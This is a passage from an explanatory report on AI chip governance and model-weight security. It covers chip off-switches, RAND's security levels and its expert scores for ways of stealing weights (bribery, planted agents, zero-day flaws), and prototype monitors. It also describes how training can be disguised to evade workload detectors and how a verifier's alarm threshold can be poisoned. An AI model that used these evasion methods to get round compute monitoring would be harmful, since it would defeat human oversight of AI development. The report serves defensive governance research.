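The retirement of older chips would help somewhat. For five recent chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training a leading model. But a chip still works after that, and a government that wants to train in secret may accept a slower one.

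O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay enlarges the pool of chips without governance features. According to the formula, if installed compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, taking four years to develop a feature instead of 18 months leaves about ten times as much compute without it. If installed compute grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the same delay leaves a little under three times as much.

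A government could also require a firmware update for the old chips, fit security devices to existing servers, or buy up and scrap whatever it could not secure. According to the forecasting essay, retrofitted devices would be more vulnerable than features built in at the factory, and scrapping would be very expensive. The essay suggests starting with the largest data centers, where each retrofit or replacement program would reach the most compute.

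### Petrie's embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of how much space a governance feature would take up on a chip. Its design uses the scattered security blocks mentioned earlier to meter the chip, and is meant to be harder to defeat than the firmware license. Each block is responsible for a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

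Every block has its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs a license for that number with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key permanently wired into its circuits, then raises its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. Because the number is different each time, an owner can't reuse an old license.

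The chip stops by default because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. The main defense is the number of blocks, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they perform. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project outside government with about $1 billion, and the aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. Divided among 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that budget comes to $10 a block.

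Attacking something the blocks share, such as the authorizer's private key, would be much cheaper, because anyone who stole the key could license every chip that relied on it. Petrie therefore suggests splitting control of the keys among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing block designs so that one cryptographic flaw would not defeat them all. The main design stores no secret that a side-channel attack could reveal, which addresses much of Ansari's concern about such attacks, but some of the alternative blocks store secrets.

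Petrie estimates the space a block needs from its largest part, the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have published a compact version of this circuit, intended for smart cards, with just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

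This is convincing evidence that the blocks would fit. Even if their circuits were less tightly packed than the rest of the chip and took up twice as much room, their share would be only 1 percent.

### What the area figure leaves out

If a governance feature took up half a percent of the area of a $30,000 chip, the extra silicon would cost less than $150, because the chip's price also covers memory, packaging and profit. But the silicon is probably one of the smaller costs of adding the feature.

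Designing the chip would be harder. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate its physical layout, and that the work would need substantial support from a leading chip designer. Engineers would have to confirm that no route through the chip avoids the blocks, because an owner could use such a route to run a job. Each alternative block design would add to this work.

Faulty blocks could also make otherwise working chips unusable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block. Discarding those chips would cost an average of $300 for every chip made, at least twice as much as the extra silicon. Petrie expects the usual methods for handling faults in chip components to reduce this risk. Manufacturers often design chips to work around faulty parts, but here any means of bypassing a block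 would also help an attacker.

Security testing would continue after the design was finished. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to detect a backdoor added at the factory. Buyers and foreign governments would want to examine the design and the handling of keys before trusting the system. The authorizer would also have to operate for as long as the chips did and keep backup keys in several places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

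Each license request sends data out of the data center. Petrie warns that operators who isolate their machines from outside networks may worry about what else could leave with it. If 10,000 blocks each sent a 128-bit number, a request would total about 160 kilobytes per chip.

Lost sales could outweigh all of these costs, since foreign customers may prefer a chip that nobody else can switch off. CNAS sees a possible gain for manufacturers, which already lose a great deal of revenue to export controls. It suggests that the government promise access to certain export markets for chips with approved security features, which would pay for development without public money. Neither Petrie's paper nor CNAS's summary estimates the size of the lost sales or the gain.

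### Comparing the estimates

An estimate is easier to use if it gives a range, explains its method and names the attacker.

| Estimate | Range | Method | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing in 3 to 6 months (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*) | One figure for each of two versions | Rough judgment and comparison with NVIDIA's mining restriction | Mainly smugglers and thieves |
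| Hardened chips in 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) | Yes | Judgment of the work remaining | Three levels, but the headline range is not tied to one |
| New secure chips in most of the stock in 2 to 5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Yes | Judgment | The best-equipped states |
| Tamper-proof chips in wide use in 6 to 12 years (*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*) | Yes | CNAS's figure less a year, plus replacement time | States |
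| Security blocks on 0.5 percent of the chip (Petrie) | No | Calculation from a published circuit | A secret $1 billion project outside government |

Only Petrie's area figure comes with a calculation that readers can check step by step, and it concerns a fairly minor cost. The lead times are judgments, and the similar numbers in CNAS, Ansari and the essay should be counted as one estimate, because Ansari repeats CNAS's figures and the essay adjusts them. There is even less evidence about money. The only development cost given in these sources is an estimate of under $1 million for software location checks.

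The ranges still support some decisions. A government that needs a mechanism within a year can plan only on methods that use existing hardware, such as firmware or inspections. One that wants chips that can resist attacks by a state should expect to wait at least several years after a manufacturer starts work. Chip companies could narrow the ranges by disclosing how long their existing security features took to get from specification to sale and how many engineers worked on them.

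## Expert interviews, workshops and industry knowledge

Some of the information that feasibility studies need isn't public, so researchers have to ask the people who hold it. Only a chipmaker knows how long its last security feature took to get from specification to sale. Chip designs are trade secrets, AI companies say little about their defenses, and intelligence agencies don't publish their best attacks.

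Many national security experts told the team behind *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of model weight theft, that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Researchers who counted only published attacks would therefore underestimate what states can do. But readers can't check most of what insiders say, and many insiders work for organizations with a stake in the answer.

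### How RAND questioned its experts

RAND's team interviewed 32 people, according to its methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). More than half worked or had worked at leading AI companies, the kind of company whose security the study was about. Fourteen were current employees, eight of them in security, and four were former employees. The rest were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats.

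The first interviews were informal. RAND's team asked which attacks AI companies should prepare for, which defenses should come first and whether the interviewee knew of public examples. The wording varied, and the team chose questions to suit each person's expertise. They also asked what interviewees thought of the more controversial suggestions they had already heard, and who else to consult.

The team used the answers and the published literature to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights. They include exploiting outdated software, guessing passwords, bribing employees, tampering with a supplier's products and taking over the site with an army. The team included most of them because it found real cases of their use. An attack without a public case could qualify if most experts who commented on it thought it was nascent but likely, or if several testified that attackers had used it in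 secret. RAND relied on testimony of secret use for a few advanced attacks by states. Readers can't verify these entries, although the team tried to give a similar public case for each.

### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' resources. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attack class with the same number.

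| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Leading state agency on a standard operation | SL4 |
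| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Top state on a top-priority operation | SL5 |

Each level builds on the one below it. SL2 mostly means applying standard industry practice everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds defenses against them, mainly by letting fewer people near the weights and making the weights harder to copy. At SL4, companies build protections into hardware because they no longer trust software alone at the most critical points.

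The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each attack. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 defenses, plus any specific defense that the attack was meant to overcome. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. These are six of the 38 sets of scores:

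| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

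Success means getting closer to the weights, so a 5 doesn't mean the attacker has an 80 percent chance of stealing them. An attacker who needed three separate steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would complete all three only about half the time.

RAND's experts gave even a top-priority state operation only a 40 to 60 percent chance of breaking physical hardware security. This estimate is relevant to the chip mechanisms discussed earlier, but RAND was mostly considering a foreign state trying to steal weights unnoticed. A state that owns the chips should have a better chance.

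RAND used the scores to assign each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1, though the team also made adjustments after consulting the experts again. For example, placing an agent as a job candidate first scores above 1 at OC4, so this rule puts the defenses against it in SL4.

The rule treats an attack with up to a 20 percent chance of success as infeasible, which is risky when attackers can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15 percent chance of success, have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND's team acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, and estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

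### What SL5 would require

In mid-2024, RAND's team wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". A company at SL5 would keep its weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers. Nobody could enter the room where the weights are stored without supervision, and strict rules on data transfer would stop even authorized staff from carrying out large amounts of data. The company would develop its hardware and software itself or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers, and mathematically verify the key hardware components. It would need eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

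Serving customers is especially difficult because a model in use has to receive requests and send answers. RAND recommends developing an AI-specific device similar to a hardware security module, which uses cryptographic keys without releasing them. It also expects companies to need help from national security agencies. RAND's team avoided measures that would require novel research, so the obstacles are mostly engineering, cost and lost productivity.

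Even SL5 would not guarantee safety. RAND defines a system at each of the four lower levels as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or infeasible. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some called this incredibly useful and cheap, and others called it ineffective and very disruptive.

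The experts RAND consulted agreed on confidential computing, which here means running a model inside a trusted execution environment. RAND called this feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. This is fairly strong testimony, because many of the experts raised the point independently. RAND's specific list of SL5 measures has weaker support, since the team had to compromise between experts who disagreed about what SL5 required.

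### How close companies are to the upper levels

Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the 2024 verification study with Scher, estimated in her May 2025 talk *Security* that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated the levels publicly.

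Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US companies to have the option of deploying SL5 by about 2028. This role makes her well placed to judge the gap, but it also gives her a reason to emphasize it. She said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which suggests that even SL2 was incomplete in places, since RAND's SL2 requires companies to store weights only on servers.

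Some of the obstacles Thiergart described are organizational. US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, dividing information strictly among staff would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers want to move to a remote data center. She also listed as an open question whether a company could serve customers at all at SL5.

Company policies describe planned security more than current security. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic planned to protect its model weights from states by the time AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress, but did not seem to be on track. AI Lab Watch also reported that Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels between SL2 and SL4, with SL4 for models that had largely replaced people in AI research. Anthropic said it had implemented its ASL-3 standard, which should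 stop most attackers, but this was its own description of its defenses. Both companies may have revised their policies since.

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models they use internally. If so, a company could improve its security and still fall further behind what its models require.

Attackers have improved too. Thiergart mentioned that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. A year earlier, RAND's experts had given amateurs at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw. RAND's scores for the weaker attackers are now probably too low, although finding a flaw is easier than using it to reach a model's weights.

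Multiplier CG's *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been developing prototypes to turn SL5 into a standard companies can adopt. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first revision of such a standard. This work fills a gap, since RAND had said that its levels were not meant to be used as a standard, but it does not show that any company has reached SL5.

Companies could provide better evidence of their security without describing their weaknesses. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) already calls for a well-funded, elite outside team to be given access to the company's designs and code and to attack it, and SL4 adds attempts to extract the model weights. A company could publish how much time and money the attackers had and whether they succeeded.

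### Foster, NVIDIA and the chip industry

Chipmakers know more than anyone else about whether chip tracking would work, and they could lose sales if governments required it. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), a summary of the magazine's report, quotes Foster recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," though he said they never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia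 Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the same report, so Foster is still the only source for the account.

A secondhand account from a sponsor of the bill is much weaker evidence than a direct admission from NVIDIA, which would be strong because the company's own trade association was arguing the opposite. Foster had also been promoting this kind of technology for some time. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) called for circuits that prove a chip's location and for licenses that expire.

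Even if Foster remembers the conversation correctly, NVIDIA and the association may have been talking about different things. The bill's toughest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. NVIDIA's representatives may have meant that its chips could send the signal, while the association may have doubted that the signal would stop smugglers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the draft bill did not specify how to verify a chip's location if an attacker had compromised its trusted execution environment, or what enforcement would follow if users faked the signals.

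NVIDIA's products are better evidence than either statement. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Tracking therefore seems feasible when the customer cooperates, but it is unclear whether it would work against a customer who wants to hide the chips.

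Congress could learn more by asking NVIDIA for a written answer that specifies the chips, the attacker, the cost and the date. NVIDIA would still have an interest in the outcome, but other engineers could check the details.

### Common faults in expert testimony

Asking interviewees whom else to consult, as RAND did, helps researchers find people with secret information. But people tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect, who may share their assumptions. If RAND had started with different interviewees, it could have found different experts and possibly arrived at different scores.

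People also tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. RAND's experts first gave their own estimates, but in later rounds they saw tentative scores and suggested changes. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, which should have reduced the effect. But most commented on only a minority of the attacks, so a score may have gone unchallenged because the experts agreed with it or because few of them considered it.

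A large panel may provide less information than its size suggests if its members rely on the same sources. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. When *r* is 0.3, a panel of 32 is about as accurate as three independent experts, and no panel of any size can be more accurate than about 3.3.

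Nobody has measured how correlated the opinions of AI governance experts are, but the field is small. Gabriel Kulp, whom RAND thanks for helping with the weight-security study, co-wrote both the O'Gara workshop paper and Baker's study of treaty verification. Lennart Heim, whom RAND also thanks, co-wrote the standard case for regulating compute. Agreement among several of these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

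Anonymity helps government and company staff speak frankly but makes their answers harder to interpret. RAND names 18 experts in its acknowledgments and thanks others who preferred not to be named. The published scores don't show how company staff differed from government specialists. A score of 3 could mean everyone put the chance near 50 percent, or half said 10 percent and half said 90. RAND reports that opinions varied most about OC4 and OC5, where public evidence is also scarcest. Readers face a similar problem when a company redacts the evidence behind an outside assessment.

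### Remedies, and which studies used them

A structured protocol can reduce anchoring and deference. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The weight-security study also collected estimates over several rounds, but it ended with in-person workshops, where participants may defer to a senior or confident colleague. Ansari controlled for anchoring more strictly by hiding the original ratings from the second rater.

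O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. For each mechanism, they describe what researchers know about its feasibility, how an adversary might attack it and which questions remain open. A workshop suits this purpose because an engineer can correct a policy researcher's mistake immediately. Workshops are less suitable for estimating probabilities unless participants write down their estimates before the discussion.

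A judgment is easier to test when it comes with a probability. RAND gave its experts definitions of success with a percentage range for each score, and later published the same definitions. By contrast, the association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", a claim that no outcome could prove wrong.

Conflict disclosure lets readers judge who might benefit from a conclusion. RAND listed its authors' employers and the number of experts of each type, and said gifts from its supporters paid for the work. One author, Dan Lahav, was at Pattern Labs. He is now chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's page about the study. A security company may gain business if AI developers aim for higher security levels, although this doesn't show that the levels are wrong.

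The least-used remedy is to score the experts' estimates once the outcomes are known. One common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An expert who gives a 90 percent chance that a secure chip will be on sale by 2029 scores 0.01 if it is and 0.81 if it isn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, the scores would show whose judgment deserves more weight.

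RAND's study did not include such a check, but researchers could test some of its scores. They could give one professional $10,000 and several weeks to try to trick staff into giving access at each of 20 consenting companies with SL1 defenses. If RAND's score of 4 for this kind of attacker (OC2) is right, about 12 to 16 of the attempts should succeed. Only an intelligence agency could run a realistic test for OC4 and OC5. Thiergart has suggested that the US intelligence community test efforts to reach SL4 and SL5. The agencies could report how often their attacks succeeded while keeping their methods secret.

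## Prototypes and laboratory tests

Experts disagree about many governance mechanisms partly because few people have built one. A working prototype proves that the parts work together and have done the job at least once, as the H100 timing demonstration did for location checks. It leaves open whether the mechanism would work on a million chips, what it would cost to run, how often it would give wrong results in daily use, and whether it would withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

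### Identifying chips without stored keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences from manufacturing, to protect location checks against attackers who extract a chip's stored key.

An AI chip has many processing units that work at the same time. Tee and Happel's program makes them race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the number each unit reads on its turn. The order of arrival differs from chip to chip, so these numbers serve as a fingerprint. A random number called a seed sets the delays in each race, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed. Before a chip is sold, somebody would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A server would later send one of those seeds to the chip, then check both the fingerprint the chip returns and how long the chip took. Using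 each seed only once stops an owner from replaying an old fingerprint.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented NVIDIA H200s. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the register and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from two checks raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

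The test was demanding because all 24 chips were the same model. By contrast, the fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) is based on how a chip rounds numbers and identifies only the chip's type, so it could not reveal that an owner had swapped one H200 for another.

Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after a chip has traveled, lost power or changed temperature. An exported chip would probably go through all three before its first check. The length of each run, about 2.9 seconds, is another weakness. An attacker who made the program 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip up to 4,350 kilometers farther away without its reply arriving late. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not ruled out such a speedup, or a simulation of the chip that answers in time.

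### From 24 chips to a million

A test of 24 chips includes only 276 pairs. If one pair in 100,000 had fingerprints too similar to tell apart, the test would have a 99.7 percent chance of including no such pair. A register of a million chips would have about 500 billion pairs, of which about five million would be too similar, so the average chip couldn't be told apart from about ten others.

This would be a serious problem for an inspector who found an unlabeled chip and searched the whole register for it. It matters less for a location check, where the server compares the answer with the record of one chip. A smuggler with 1,000 spare chips would have only about a 1 percent chance of owning a double of that chip.

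Using more seeds would reduce the number of confusable pairs in the register. If two seeds gave independent evidence, the false-match rate would fall to one in ten billion, leaving only about 50 such pairs. But chips that are similar on one seed may also be similar on others, and Tee and Happel compared all 24 chips on only two seeds.

Honest owners could also fail the check. The confidence interval allows for an error rate of up to 1.5 percent, which would mean 15,000 wrong results a day if a million chips were each checked once a day.

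### What 95 percent accuracy means when training runs are rare

Workload classifiers have a similar problem. The 95 percent accuracy that Ansari cites is an early result from the MIT Supercloud, a cooperative cluster. Suppose a data center runs 100,000 jobs and one in a thousand is a large training run. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 percent accurate. A classifier that is right about 95 percent of each kind of job would catch 95 of the 100 training runs, but it would also wrongly flag 4,995 of the other 99,900 jobs, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

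*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. Its classifier uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Over about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, it caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. The table applies these rates to the same 100,000 jobs and adds a hypothetical classifier with far fewer false alarms.

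| Classifier | Training runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent accurate on both kinds of job | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 99 | 3,057 | 3.1% |
| Hypothetical, with 0.1 percent false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to 30-second stretches of work, so using them for whole jobs is a simplification. A run that lasts weeks gives the verifier many such stretches, and averaging over them would reduce chance errors. Averaging would not help with an honest job that resembles training throughout.

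Even with so many false alarms, the classifier could be useful for screening, because a verifier could examine about 3,200 jobs instead of 100,000 and miss only about one training run in a hundred. This would be practical if a few questions to the operator could settle most alarms, but much less practical if each alarm required a site visit.

### Tests against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tested their classifier over five rounds against 20 families of disguise, such as adding idle time, imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing training with inference. In the first round, the original classifier caught between 6 and 96 percent of disguised training, depending on the disguise. After they retrained it on examples of a disguise, it caught all training hidden that way, but it did worse on disguises it had not seen. The hardest of these came from an attacker who could inspect the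 previous classifier, and the retrained version caught 43 to 87 percent of the training they hid.

Large training runs may be harder to hide than these figures suggest. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, although no test used more than eight. All of these results assume that the operator cannot falsify the chip's readings, and preventing that would require secure hardware.

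In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It also detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the four disguises tested, even when it had been given no examples of that disguise.

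The remaining disguise mixed inference with brief low-rank adaptation updates, which change only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the short dip in power when the weights change, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence about how well the classifier would detect untested ones.

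Their disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, the 29-day run in the earlier example would take about 94 days, which is a substantial delay but far short of the hundredfold one that Scher and Thiergart want.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

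Kimpson also found a way to make the detector fail without the verifier noticing. The verifier sets the alarm threshold using recordings of permitted work, which lasted about 28 minutes in this test. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings raised the threshold enough that the detector missed every sample from one of the disguised runs. The detector still flagged ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it that way would have thought it was working.

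A power meter for a whole data center would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power data to test whether such a meter could detect AI training. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Under the strongest disguise, 13 percent of runs escaped detection for a whole day, but in small training experiments this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute. The simulation indicates that the meter must take at least two readings a second, but it cannot show how well the method would work in a real data center.

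### Network monitors and verified inference

The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design was still a research task in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommended developing an open-source version, perhaps based on existing security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Researchers have published more measurements for network monitors and verified inference than for the guarantee processor.

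For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a monitor for the connection limits that Scher and Thiergart favor. They linked two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, and installed software that recorded the traffic between them. Training traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, while image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

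Another test used DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately and only occasionally combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours at the proposed limit, whereas the ordinary run could send its 10 terabytes in little more than an hour at full speed.

The limit leaves little room for some honest uses. Image generation reached 70 percent of it with only one request every two seconds, and loading a model at the start exceeded it. The bigger weakness is that the software runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover has to attest that the software covers every connection and that nobody has altered the figures.

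A network tap would rely less on the prover's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the companies Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) specifies a tap for all traffic entering or leaving a data center, with no processor that both sides must trust. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Such a tap would make it harder to take the results of secret work out of the building, but would not directly prevent the work. Taps between the chips could help, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about whether the optical signal would remain strong enough after splitting and whether factories could make enough of the hardware.

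*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for verified inference that compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, but if the provider and verifier use the same random seed, the verifier can work out which token the model should have chosen. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The rest differed because of rounding, so the method scores the size of the differences over many tokens.

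Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this method would catch a provider that saved money by storing the weights at much lower precision. With 300 tokens, the method gave the dishonest provider a higher score than an honest one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different types of chip. The provider does no extra computing, and the verifier can process a finished answer faster than the provider generated it. By comparison, a zero-knowledge system they cite takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion weights. Specialized chips might speed this up, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that only three of the hardware designs it surveyed had been evaluated on a machine-learning model.

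DiFR can confirm declared answers, but undeclared work on the same chips would leave no trace in those answers. Memory wipes could help. The operator fills a machine's memory with data calculated from the verifier's seed, and the verifier asks for random pieces of that data under a short time limit. If the operator can supply them, there should be almost no room left in memory for a hidden model. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes for a tray of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or more than 24 hours if it included the disks. Done weekly, the shorter wipe would use 0.4 percent of the machine's time and the longer one at least 14 percent.

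Amodo is now piloting network taps and DiFR together on a rack of H200s, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The supporting work is less advanced. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo, in its own progress tracker, grades tap installation and the security of the verifier's servers "not on track". Nobody had begun red-teaming the system that reruns the work.

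### What a persuasive prototype study would report

A persuasive study would report how many chips it tested as well as how many recordings it made. Gargiulo and Kulp made 1,610 recordings and Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours, but each study used only one H200 hosted by Amodo, possibly the same one.

If a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that fewer than one in a million pairs of chips have matching fingerprints would therefore require about three million pairs without a match. Roughly 2,450 chips would supply that many pairs, though this calculation assumes the pairs are independent. Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per chip per year would require three chip-years without a false alarm, such as 36 chips running ordinary customer workloads for a month.

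The study would also describe its failures, especially those that produced no warning, as Kimpson did. Amodo set a good example by publishing a correction after its original wipe times did not account for part of a security requirement.

In the workload studies, the researchers who built the detectors also chose the disguises used to test them. Outside attackers with access to the full design would be a harder test, especially if they had time to adapt and earned a reward for each success. RAND already calls for this kind of testing in weight security. The study could report every attempt and the resources each successful one required.

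Running costs should include the work of resolving alarms. Even if each chip raised only one false alarm per year, and each false alarm took two hours to resolve, a site with 10,000 chips would need nine or ten full-time engineers for false alarms alone.

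## Observing large training runs from outside

Most of these detectors need a probe, a network tap or monitoring software on the premises. A government that suspects an undeclared project has none of these, so it must find the data center, work out whether its chips are training a model, and estimate the size of the run, all without the owner's help. Outside researchers can find many of these data centers, but they have much less evidence about what the chips are doing, and they have often overestimated the size of individual runs.

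### Finding the data center

Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centers. SemiAnalysis makes a competing database but sells it to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and study AI data centers. They usually start from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or someone else's database. If they know only the county, they search free low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land, then buy sharper images of the likely sites. Unlike warehouses, AI data centers have large cooling units outside, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. Permits for the diesel generators often give their number and capacity, and thermal images from drones help show whether a site is running.

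The researchers then estimate the site's power from its cooling. They count the cooling units and their fans, and infer each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. They then work out how many chips that power could supply, usually guessing the type of chip from what the owner has recently bought.

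Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where another estimate was available, the cooling model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. The researchers had tuned the model on some of the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the wrong cooling model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

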